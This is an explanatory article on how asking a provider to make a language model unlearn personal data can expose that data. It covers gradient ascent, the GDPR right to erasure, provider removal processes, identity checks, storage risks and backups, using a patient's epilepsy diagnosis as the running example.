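# How requesting machine unlearning can expose the data it is meant to protect

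## What an unlearning request asks for and what a forget set contains

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Cao and Yang gave the idea its modern form in 2015. Interest has grown since then because privacy laws let people demand the erasure of their personal data, and because large language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text verbatim. Most unlearning methods need a copy of the data whose influence they remove, so a person who wants something forgotten may have to hand it over again, which can expose it.

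Suppose a patient described their epilepsy diagnosis in an online support group, under their own name. A company copied the page along with billions of others and trained a chatbot on the collection. Years later, the patient types their name into the chatbot and gets back the diagnosis, the drug and the year. The patient asks the company to remove this history. Here the patient is the *user*, the person who asks for the removal of data, and the company is the *provider*, the organisation that runs the model and would carry out the unlearning.

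### Why deleting the file leaves the model unchanged

The provider could quickly delete its stored copy of the page, but the chatbot would still give the same answer, because the answer comes from the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, software takes a small batch of text and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted that text. It then computes the *gradient*, a list of numbers that measure how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

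Nobody can simply subtract the patient's page after training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that each update starts from the parameters left by all earlier updates, so every update after the page depends on it to some degree. The order of the batches is also random, and no efficient method measures what one record contributed to the final parameters. The provider could go back only if it had saved a *snapshot*, a stored version of the parameters, from before the page was used in training. It would then have to repeat all the training that followed.

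### Forget set, retain set and the standard of success

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set the problem out formally. Let $D$ be the training data. The *forget set* $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence should go, and the *retain set* $R = D \setminus F$ is the part that keeps its influence. Training on $D$ produces the *original model* $\Theta_D$. An unlearning procedure takes the original model and the forget set and returns the *unlearned model* $\Theta'$. *Exact unlearning* requires that

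$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch on the retain set and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the parameters that could result. The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data end with different parameters, so a mismatch between two particular models proves nothing about what data went into them.

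Retraining from scratch meets this standard by construction, and some procedures reach the same result with less computation. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine the predictions by vote, so a deletion requires retraining only one small model. Their method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large image collection, where it also reduced accuracy considerably until they added further techniques. Yoon and colleagues consider exact unlearning rarely attainable for large language models. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), the energy alone for one training run can cost several million dollars.

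*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model so that it comes close to a retrained one. One common way to define "close" requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no outcome is more than about 11 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other, so an observer who sees only the finished model can barely tell unlearning from retraining.

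Formally, $F$ is a well-defined subset of the training data, but its records can be hard to find. For the patient, they might be the original post, three reposts, a reply that quotes it and a data broker's summary. In *RWKU*, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real people from language models, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out that a model's memory of one fact may come from many training records, and compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. In practice, the forget set is whatever the provider can find or the user can supply, and every item in the patient's forget set contains the diagnosis.

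### One step of gradient ascent

Retraining never runs the patient's text through a model again. The provider has to know which records to leave out, but it computes only on the retain set. Most approximate methods, by contrast, compute directly on the forget set. The simplest is *gradient ascent*, which is training in reverse. For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ of $T$ words, the usual loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ is

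$$L(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. Gradient ascent adds it:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $|F|$ is the number of texts in the forget set and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient. The step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set.

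The patient's data enters through the $x_t$, which are the literal words of the post. Suppose the text reads "diagnosed with epilepsy", and after "diagnosed with" the model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 0.9 and "asthma" 0.04. A language model assigns each candidate word a raw score before it computes probabilities. The derivative of the loss at this position with respect to a word's score is that word's probability, minus one if it is the word in the text. The derivative is therefore $-0.1$ for "epilepsy" and $+0.04$ for "asthma", so moving up the gradient lowers the score of "epilepsy" and raises every other score. If the patient had blacked out the diagnosis before sending the text, or written "a neurological condition" instead, the step would lower the scores of the wrong words.

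Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to produce a model that matches a retrained one. A model that had never seen the post might still sometimes guess "epilepsy", so driving the word's probability towards zero can overshoot. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent as output suppression and would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at equivalence with retraining. The wider literature still calls gradient ascent an unlearning method, and many of the experiments on leakage use it or something close to it.

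### Attacks, guarantees and test collections

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. The attacker trains imitation models on known data, observes how their predictions differ between records inside and outside the training set, and looks for the same pattern in the target model. If a model was trained only on an epilepsy clinic's patient files, finding that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

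*Reconstruction* recovers the content of a record, such as the drug, the year or the wording of the post, as well as the fact that a developer used it. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the record, whereas membership inference starts with a candidate record and tests whether the developer used it.

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Developers usually obtain it by adding random noise during training, which limits how much anyone can infer about a single record. It does not replace unlearning because, as Bourtoule and colleagues note, each record still contributes slightly to a differentially private model, while forgetting requires that it contribute nothing.

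Three test collections recur in work on language models:

- TOFU holds questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so that researchers know exactly which data to remove and can compare the result with a retrained model.
- MUSE scores unlearning on six criteria, among them verbatim recall, remembered facts and vulnerability to membership inference.
- WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which makes it a test of lost capability and not of deleted records.

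### What the law requires and what providers do

The patient's legal claim in the European Union rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, lists six grounds for a request in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). These include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data the organisation no longer needs. An organisation can refuse under five exceptions: freedom of expression, legal or official duties, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Article 17 also calls for erasure "without undue delay", which is hard to reconcile with keeping a forget set until unlearning is finished.

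*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* argues that the right applies to personal data inside a language model, but concedes that unlearning methods were far from ready for use. That had changed little by October 2026, when Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, judged the methods "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments" and treated individual deletion from a model's parameters as a future possibility.

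Large providers publicly offer narrower options. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes how people can ask the company to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, the outcome of a request to correct or remove inaccurate output depends on the law and on "the technical capabilities of our models". The company also trains its models to decline questions about private details such as addresses, according to OpenAI's *Consumer privacy*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* offers people in some jurisdictions a form to object to the processing of their data or ask for inaccurate responses to be corrected.

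Anthropic tells people who want their data removed from its training material that it does not link such data to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's records. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that when someone deletes a conversation with the chatbot Claude, the company leaves it out of future training. This is dataset deletion, which affects the next model but does not change existing ones.

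In these documents, none of the three companies promises to alter a trained model's parameters because one person asked. Their published commitments concern filters, refusals and future datasets, though what they do internally is not public. A filter that blocks answers containing the patient's name still leaves the diagnosis in the parameters, and Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which rephrased questions or a little further training brought back information that a model had seemed to forget. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removing data's influence and suppressing outputs as interchangeable leads to confusion about what these methods can do for legal compliance.

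The patient also has to hand over data to request a filter. OpenAI asks for the personal details in question, links to the chats that show them, detailed reasons and proof of identity. Anthropic asks for a name, an email address and details such as screenshots or the prompt. The patient's request to either company would probably contain the diagnosis, even though neither has offered to unlearn it.

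### Secondary information leakage

Researchers use the term *secondary information leakage* when trying to make a model forget data exposes that data. The term comes from Jin and colleagues, who published the RWKU benchmark in June 2024. They observed that a forget set may contain private or copyrighted material, which could leak when it is given to the model again during unlearning. This was one reason they designed the benchmark to supply only the name of the person to forget.

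In April 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues adopted the term in *From Anchors to Supervision* to motivate MAGE, a method that works from a short description of the person. They placed the danger earlier, when the user uploads the forget set, which could be "intercepted or mishandled".

Neither paper measures the risk. Both test how well models forget and how much else they lose in the process, so the leakage remains a plausible assumption, with no estimate of how often it happens or how much it reveals. Li and colleagues also somewhat overstate the case when they say that most existing methods require the *user* to provide the forget set. The formal definitions require only that somebody provide it. In the version by Bourtoule and colleagues, the provider already holds the training data and the user merely withdraws permission. The user has to hand over the data again when the provider has discarded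 the records or cannot find them, and Anthropic's account of its own training data suggests that this may be normal for text from the web.

The patient's history could leak in two ways, which call for different defences. One is through the submitted forget set, which is sent to the provider and stored until someone uses it. Anyone who intercepts the message or can open the stored file can read the diagnosis without any knowledge of machine learning. This can happen even if the provider refuses the request.

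The other route is the change that unlearning causes in the model. Rearranging the gradient-ascent step gives

$$\theta' - \theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta),$$

so someone with snapshots from before and after can subtract one from the other and obtain a quantity computed from the patient's words. Real unlearning takes many steps and usually mixes in training on retained data, which blurs the picture. People who can only question the chatbot have less to work with, but they can still compare its answers before and after. *CRFU* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes how such attacks work: the attacker imitates the change on similar data and trains a second model to infer from it what the provider erased. Effective unlearning has to change some outputs, and those differences are the attacker's material.

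Neither encrypting the patient's message nor using exact unlearning would prevent this kind of exposure. Exact unlearning is defined by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, and the definition does not limit what someone can infer by comparing the unlearned model with the original. Even if a provider found the post in its own archive, without asking the patient for anything, and retrained perfectly, anyone who had kept access to the original model could still look for what had changed.

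## What the provider and others can see when a forget set is sent

Before anyone changes a model parameter, the patient has to write down what the chatbot revealed and send it to the provider with proof of identity. Several people may then read the request, including some who work for other companies. The table covers the request from its first draft to the training run. The last two rows are inferences from how approximate unlearning works.

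| Step | Who can read the content | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | The provider, if the patient collects evidence in its chatbot, and anyone who reviews chats for it | The provider trains a later model on the chat, or a reviewer copies it |
| Proving identity | Whoever checks the documents, sometimes a contractor | A thief takes the document images |
| Uploading | Only the patient and the provider, if the connection is encrypted | The patient uses ordinary email, a fake site or an infected computer |
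| Support desk | Agents of the provider or a contractor | An agent misuses the request or loses a password |
| Ticket system | Everyone with access to the queue, and often the company that hosts it | An intruder logs in as an agent |
| Engineering review | Privacy staff, lawyers and engineers | Someone pastes the text into an email or a shared document |
| Training run | The engineers who run it and the administrators of the machines | The file stays in shared storage, or software prints it in a log |

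### Writing the request

The patient first has to show that the chatbot gives out the diagnosis. OpenAI advises people to cite the web addresses that appear in the chats, in addition to the chat links, reasons and identity document described earlier. Its reviewers consider how sensitive the information is (health is one of the company's examples), whether it is still relevant and what harm its appearance could do. A request that only asks to remove a name gives them little to consider, so a patient who wants to succeed has good reason to add that the information is medical, that the last seizure was nine years ago and that a recruiter has already mentioned the diagnosis.

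Collecting the evidence creates another copy of the diagnosis, because the patient has to ask the chatbot about themselves and save the conversation to get a link. In its privacy policy for South Korea, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to train its models on the content people provide, though they can opt out. A patient who doesn't opt out first could put the diagnosis into a later model's training data while proving that the current model has memorized it. By contrast, in May 2025 Meta trained on conversations with its chatbots and offered no way to object, according to HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority.

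Meta also requires more information from outsiders than from its own users. People with a Facebook or Instagram account can object to training on their public posts without giving a reason. For data that Meta collected elsewhere on the web or licensed from other companies, there is a separate form that requires more detail and supporting documents, according to HmbBfDI. The patient would need this form if their support group was not on one of Meta's networks. *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training*, a consumer guide from All About Cookies, lists what to enter: personal information, relevant prompts and screenshots.

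The patient would get little in return. An early version of the form let people request deletion, according to Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*. By November 2025, when Briceño (2025) examined it for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, people could use it only to report answers that contained someone's personal information. In *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, Saltman, who writes for a business that sells deletion software, quotes Meta's explanation that the company does not store third-party data in a way that shows whose it is, and does not offer to delete it.

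Google puts a "Report legal issue" option in the menu below each answer from its Gemini chatbot and takes requests through its Help Center. A patient who sends ordinary feedback instead may send more than they intended, because Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files they uploaded, even if they have told it not to save their activity. Trained reviewers read this material. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the sender's account, but the patient's name remains in any question where they typed it.

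### Proving identity

The provider then has to find out whether the sender is the person in the text. Article 12(6) of the GDPR lets an organisation ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the sender's identity. Article 11 covers organisations that do not know whose data they hold, as is common for developers who train on web text. *The Security Implications of Data Subject Rights* (2019) explains that such an organisation need not collect data just to identify people, but it may not refuse extra data that a person offers.

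CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, applies these rules to AI. A developer may demand a document only if it reasonably doubts that the data belong to the applicant. It may use the extra information only to handle the request, which would rule out training on it. Following a 2024 opinion of the EDPB, CNIL holds that people's rights extend to the model itself unless the model is anonymous. It recommends that developers tell applicants in advance what would help find their data, such as an image, an online pseudonym, the addresses of the web pages concerned or the prompts that bring up the data.

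The guidance has also shifted some of the work onto the applicant. In the version it replaced, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), CNIL told developers who collect web pages to keep each page's address so that they could tell people where their data came from. It also warned that the need to handle requests could not justify overly intrusive methods. The 2026 text does not require a record of every address, so developers have to store less about everyone in the collection, but the patient may now have to find and supply the addresses.

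OpenAI asks every applicant for a government-issued ID or an alternative proof, which looks stricter than CNIL's rule that a developer should ask only when in doubt about the applicant's identity. OpenAI can reasonably defend this because it accepts requests from people without an account, and it has no login to link them to the name in the request. Without any check, a stranger could also have accurate information about somebody else suppressed.

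Researchers have measured how badly identity checks can fail for *access requests*, in which a person asks an organisation for a copy of their data. The comparison is imperfect, because an access request brings data out while a removal request sends it in, but both depend on someone deciding, usually from a few emails, whether the sender is genuine. For *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) sent about 150 organisations requests in Knerr's name, with her consent, from an email account made for the purpose. The imagined attacker started with only her name, email addresses and phone number. Of the organisations that held data about her, around a quarter sent sensitive information without checking who had asked. Another 15 per cent asked for proof that Pavur and Knerr thought an attacker could easily steal or forge. They obtained material ranging from public records to account passwords and Social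 Security numbers.

In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR “Right of Access”*, Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019) impersonated two of their co-authors and obtained personal data from 15 of 55 organisations, including financial transactions and location history. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) cites a larger test in which researchers sent 334 requests and 58 organisations supplied data without any check.

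The first two studies date from the GDPR's early days and involved only three consenting victims in total, so their success rates are a poor guide to what an AI company would do in 2026. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies* (2022) notes that earlier work mostly blamed badly implemented policies and a lack of security knowledge, which organisations can correct. Di Martino and colleagues' finding about logins still applies. Of the 55 organisations they tested, 14 accepted requests only from people who had logged in, and none of those 14 disclosed anything.

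The patient can't benefit from that, because no account with the provider connects them to a post it copied from another site. Some other checks don't require a passport scan. *GDPR* (2020), a study of how websites handle access requests, found organisations using sworn declarations, phone calls and questions about a person's date of birth or address. An impostor could look up the answers to many such questions. The provider therefore has to choose between a weak check that lets impostors through and a strong one that leaves it or its contractor holding a collection of identity documents.

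### The upload and what happens after it

Web forms normally use transport encryption, which browsers indicate with a padlock. The browser and the provider's server agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other. Someone who controls a café's wireless network can see that the patient's laptop connected to the provider, when it connected and roughly how much it sent, but can't read the diagnosis. The protection fails if malware on the laptop reads the form before it is encrypted, or if the patient fills in a convincing copy on a criminal's site.

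Email is less secure because mail servers usually, but not always, encrypt the connection between them, and readable copies remain in the mailboxes at both ends. Pavur and Knerr exploited this in a letter that cited the UK regulator's guidance that email is a risky way to send personal data, and offered proof of identity only through a secure online portal. They expected some organisations without a portal to accept weaker proof or none.

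Transport encryption ends at the provider's server, which decrypts the request so that an agent can read it. Encrypting the server's disks would protect the request if somebody stole them, but not if an intruder logged in as an agent, because the system decrypts each ticket for anyone logged in that way.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed an intrusion of roughly this kind. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), someone broke into a customer-support contractor to extort a ransom from Discord. The intruder may have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 people, which the contractor used to review appeals about age. Names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support agents were also at risk. Discord cut off the contractor's access to its ticket system and reported that passwords and conversations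 on the platform itself were safe.

The parties dispute how large the breach was and who was to blame. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have taken more than two million ID photos. According to Proton, which sells privacy software, the contractor 5CA denied that its systems had been hacked or that it had handled government IDs for Discord, but acknowledged that human error might have played a part.

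This incident is also only an analogy, since nobody involved had asked a model to forget anything, but it resembles the patient's situation. Transport encryption made no difference because the intruder targeted data that had already arrived. Only people who had contacted support were at risk. The stolen support messages are a closer match to an unlearning request than the ID photos are, because the patient's message would contain the diagnosis.

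People working for a provider can see users' personal data without any break-in. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reported the accounts of four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. The workers said users had shared real names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies, and that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see and has rules for handling personal information, although it lets them see some of it for work on personalisation. These were ordinary chats, not removal requests, but the chat that the patient creates as evidence is also an ordinary chat until someone attaches it to a request.

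If the provider agreed to unlearn, an engineer would have to turn the ticket into training examples. Some methods train on questions and answers, so six web pages might become one line containing the question "Which illness does this patient have?", with the patient's name, and the answer "epilepsy". That line would be easier to read and search for than anything the patient sent. The engineer would then need to test the unlearned model with similar questions. CNIL recommends that developers of generative models set up a procedure for such queries, for example with a list of chosen prompts. The diagnosis could then be in the ticket, the training file, the test file and perhaps the logs.

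A filter needs less material, but it may still need the patient's name. CNIL would rather developers use general rules that stop a system from producing personal data than keep a list of the people who have exercised their rights. It tells developers who do keep such a list to secure it. Anyone who obtained the list would know who wanted their information kept out of the system's output.

People outside the company can also learn of the request. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that erases personal data must notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the provider had shared its collection of web pages with three partners, all three might learn that it had erased the patient's record.

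Research on unlearning has paid little attention to this path. In their survey of threats, Liu and colleagues sort attackers into people who contribute training data, people who submit unlearning requests and people who use the model. A support agent, a contractor or someone listening on the network fits none of these roles. Li and colleagues mention interception and mishandling, but neither they nor Jin and colleagues cite a case of either. The argument therefore rests on analogies such as the Discord case, not on a confirmed leak of a forget set. One reason may be that few such forget sets exist yet.

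### Whether the provider already has the data

How much an unlearning request newly exposes to the provider depends on what the request contains. A provider could argue that receiving the patient's data again exposes nothing new, because there would be nothing to unlearn if it didn't already have the data.

Suppose the company that runs the support group had trained the chatbot itself and still kept every post under its author's account. The patient could log in, select the post and withdraw permission to use it, as in the setting that Bourtoule and colleagues studied. The request would only need to contain a record number. The company would learn nothing new about the patient's epilepsy, so its reply is mostly right in this case. But it would learn that the patient wants this post gone, which singles the post out from the other 400 they wrote. A support agent handling the request might also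 open a record they had never had reason to see.

A web address can also identify the record if the provider has indexed its collection by address. It conceals less than a record number because, if the page is still online, anyone who reads the ticket can open the link and read the diagnosis.

The reply is weaker when the patient has to gather the material. In the example, the post and the five texts that copy, quote or summarise it are scattered among billions of pages. CNIL accepts that such a collection can be very hard to search by keyword, and that a developer generally has no need to know who is in it. The patient would do the search for the provider and send the results in a single file under their own name.

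Each of the six texts may already have been in the archive, but the file links them to one another. It also confirms that they concern this patient and not someone else with the same name, which an archive alone cannot do. Di Martino and colleagues found organisations making this mistake and sending out data about other people with a similar or identical name. The file may also confirm that the diagnosis is correct, and it adds a current email address and a photograph.

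Someone inside the company with access to the archive and a good index could find much of the same text by searching for the patient's name, though having the forget set saves effort and removes doubt. A support agent or an intruder in the ticket system may have no access to the archive, so the forget set could be their only way to see the material.

The request would disclose more if the patient had posted under a nickname. CNIL suggests a pseudonym as one detail a person might supply to help the developer find their data. Anyone who saw the nickname next to a passport scan could connect the patient's legal name to everything else posted under that nickname, including posts outside the request.

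The file would also make a forged access request more rewarding. Before the patient wrote in, the provider could truthfully tell an impostor that it couldn't find the patient's data. Afterwards, an employee who searched the ticket system for the patient's name could find all six texts in one place and might send them to the impostor.

The provider's reply fails for facts it never had. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confess What You Know* that people can specify which details they want removed but cannot see which ones the model memorised. A careful patient might list everything that could come up, including the hospital, a second drug and a sister with the same condition. If none of this was in the training data, the request discloses it all for the first time, including the condition of a sister who never agreed to share it. Kim and colleagues also found that trying to unlearn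 such facts damages the model.

Disputing a false answer can expose even more data. Suppose the chatbot had invented the epilepsy. CNIL recognises that this can happen, since a model can produce statements about a person from patterns in other people's data. OpenAI expects anyone who disputes an answer's accuracy to provide reliable supporting evidence, and says that it cannot investigate disputed facts itself. A healthy person described as epileptic might therefore have to send a neurologist's letter to prove otherwise, which would give the provider a genuine medical record when it previously had only a false statement.

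Proof of identity is also usually new to the provider, even when the rest of the request only points to a record it already holds. A passport scan contains a document number, a date of birth and a photograph, which are unlikely to have all been in the training data. Some of the people whose ID photos were at risk in the Discord incident had sent them only to appeal a decision about their age.

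## Storing the forget set until the model has been changed

Suppose the provider agrees to unlearn the patient's six texts and puts them in a training file. If it uses gradient ascent or another method that computes on the forget set, it has to keep the file until the method has run, which may be months later. It then needs the same texts to check the result.

### Why providers wait

Much of the work of unlearning hardly changes with the number of people who have asked. Engineers have to run the procedure, test that the model still works and release the new version, whether the forget set holds one person's posts or a thousand people's. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) mention in passing, in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, that organisations often collect requests and process them in batches, and that the data may wait for months. This is better read as an expectation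 than as an observation of what the large chatbot companies do, since those companies don't publicly offer to unlearn one person's data.

Bourtoule and colleagues worked out how much a provider saves by waiting. Suppose it holds $N$ records, split equally into $S$ shards with a separate model for each, and $K$ people each ask it to remove one record. If it handles the requests one by one, it retrains on about $KN/S$ records in total. If it saves them up, it can expect to retrain on

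$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

records, because several requests may fall in the same shard and one retraining then serves them all. With a million records, 20 requests and a single undivided model, the total is about 20 million records one by one and about one million in a batch. With 20 shards, it is about one million one by one and 641,000 in a batch. Waiting saves 95 per cent of the work for the undivided model and 36 per cent for the sharded one. Providers don't normally split a large language model into shards, so they have the stronger reason to wait.

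These formulas describe retraining, which never uses the forget set. A provider that retrains could delete the patient's file on the day it accepts the request and start retraining three months later. The chatbot would go on revealing the diagnosis in the meantime, but the provider would not need to store the texts. It would have to keep the rest of the training data, including everyone else's posts from the support group, for as long as it wanted to be able to retrain. CNIL does not require developers who cannot identify the people in their data to keep a training set just so they can answer later requests.

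Testing is the other reason to keep the forget set. Newatia and colleagues judge an unlearned model partly by its accuracy on the forget set and partly by how well a membership inference attack picks out the forgotten records. Their method, RELOAD, can unlearn without the forget set, but these tests require it. In *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access* (2026), Song, Yang and colleagues propose GFOES, another method that works without the forget set, and define success as a large rise in the model's loss on the forgotten data. Researchers can measure this rise because they experiment on public image collections and still have a copy of the data. A provider that had deleted the patient's texts could only question the chatbot about the patient, and the provider would have to remember that the chatbot should no longer answer "epilepsy".

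### How the risk builds up

Newatia and colleagues write the risk to a user at time $t$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \mathcal{R}_D(t) + \mathcal{R}_M(t).$$

*Dataset risk*, $\mathcal{R}_D$, comes from the stored data, for example when a criminal breaks in or a curious employee opens a record. *Model risk*, $\mathcal{R}_M$, is the additional risk from a model trained on the data, for example when someone reconstructs a record from its parameters. Both are rates, and neither can be negative, so the cumulative risk up to time $T$,

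$$\int_0^T \mathcal{R}_D(t)\,dt + \int_0^T \mathcal{R}_M(t)\,dt,$$

grows for as long as the provider keeps the data and the model.

This example assumes that intruders breach the provider's storage at a rate of 2 per cent a year, though nobody has measured the rate for forget sets. If the patient's file waits three months, the dataset risk is $0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.005$, or about a 0.5 per cent chance that someone steals it. If the provider ran unlearning once a quarter, the average applicant would wait only six weeks, which would halve the risk.

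How much this risk matters depends on whether the provider still had the data before the request. If it had already stored the patient's post for six years, the chance of a breach in that time was about 11 per cent at the same rate, and three more months add little. If it had discarded its copy and the patient supplied a new one, the request creates the entire 0.5 per cent risk.

A single breach could expose everyone in the same queue. With 1,000 people waiting, the expected number of victims is five, but most likely either nobody's data leaks or everybody's does. The stored file would also list people who wanted something hidden, so it might attract more attacks than the assumed rate allows for.

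Newatia and colleagues treat the risk as over once the provider has deleted the data and finished unlearning. Their sum therefore covers only part of the harm that an unlearning request could cause the patient. It includes the harm from waiting but leaves out what someone could learn by comparing the changed model with an older version.

### Whether the law requires deletion first

Song and colleagues argue that "data deletion must precede unlearning" and must be irreversible, because the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay. They add that a provider that unlearns first may cache or duplicate the data and so violate the principle of storage limitation, under which organisations keep personal data no longer than they need it. Newatia and colleagues argue instead that the GDPR "permits temporary retention of data to facilitate downstream unlearning", because lawmakers cannot demand what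 is technically infeasible. They would like the law to become stricter as methods that don't need the forget set improve.

Article 17(1) of the regulation, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, does not specify whether a file must be deleted before or after a model is changed, and it does not explicitly permit keeping data for unlearning.

CNIL's guidance partly supports each side. The developer first carries out the request in the training dataset and then retrains the model, which is the order that Song and colleagues want. But CNIL also allows the developer to retrain periodically and cover several requests at once. The developer normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex or there are many requests, as long as it informs the person. With that extension, a quarterly retraining schedule could just fit. If the next training run is further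 away, CNIL suggests filtering the system's outputs until then. *AI and GDPR*, CNIL's announcement of its recommendations, adds that the authority may allow flexible timelines and that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify refusing a request.

This tolerance applies only to the time needed to change the model. Retraining doesn't require the patient's texts, so a delay in retraining is no reason to keep them. The case is harder when a provider keeps the texts because it has chosen gradient ascent, which requires them. The provider could invoke the exception for processing required by a legal obligation, arguing that it must erase the data from the model and needs the texts to do so. But the exception covers only what the obligation requires, so the argument is weaker if the provider could have retrained the model or used another method that works without the forget set.

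The EDPB expects some delays and recommends safeguards for them. If an organisation intends to comply but needs time for technical reasons, it could anonymise the data in the meantime. Gradient ascent would then not work, because it requires the patient's actual words. While an organisation is still deciding whether to grant a request, the EDPB suggests restricting the data under Article 18 of the GDPR. The organisation can then store the data but use it only for a few purposes or with the person's consent. A provider could adapt this to unlearning by restricting access to the file and asking the patient to consent to one use of it.

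Song and colleagues' practice is sound, though the rule they state is stricter than Article 17. Newatia and colleagues are right that regulators allow some time, but keeping requests queued for more than three months would need a better justification than convenience.

### Backups and older models

Deleting the working file may leave copies in backups. The EDPB collected answers from 764 organisations through 32 data protection authorities for its 2026 report, and half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing data from backups on request. Some waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, for instance after a month. Others said they could not change part of a backup they had to preserve as a whole.

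The EDPB has some sympathy with this. Backups protect people's data against accidents and ransomware, and altering a backup can damage it. If an organisation does not alter its backup, the EDPB wants it to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again after restoring a system. Otherwise a provider that recovered from a crash could bring back the patient's file a month after deleting it. The EDPB also acknowledges that organisations may need guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. One organisation used a tool that gathered a person's data from all its systems, moved it to a separate system that employees couldn't open and erased it a month later. This protects the data from staff, but for a month all the data the organisation holds on that person is in one place.

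Providers also have reasons to keep snapshots of the model. Engineers will want to restore the original if the unlearned chatbot answers badly, and an auditor may want to compare the two. Bourtoule and colleagues' method relies on snapshots. It divides each shard into slices, adds the slices to the training one at a time and saves the parameters before each addition. A deletion then requires retraining only from the last snapshot taken before the record was added. One of their experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each, which produced 1,000 snapshots. If the patient's post is in slice 30 of its shard, the snapshots taken before slices 31 to 50 were all influenced by it, and the provider has to replace those 20 as well as the finished model.

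An attacker who has snapshots from before and after unlearning may be able to recover some of the post, even though a snapshot doesn't contain it as readable text. Deleting the provider's snapshots doesn't remove copies held elsewhere. CNIL suggests that developers use contracts to make customers run only a regularly updated version, and encourage anyone with an earlier version to delete or replace it. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can do little more than ask people to delete or replace their copies.

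### A court order to keep deleted conversations

A court may also order a provider to keep data. The New York Times and other news publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris.

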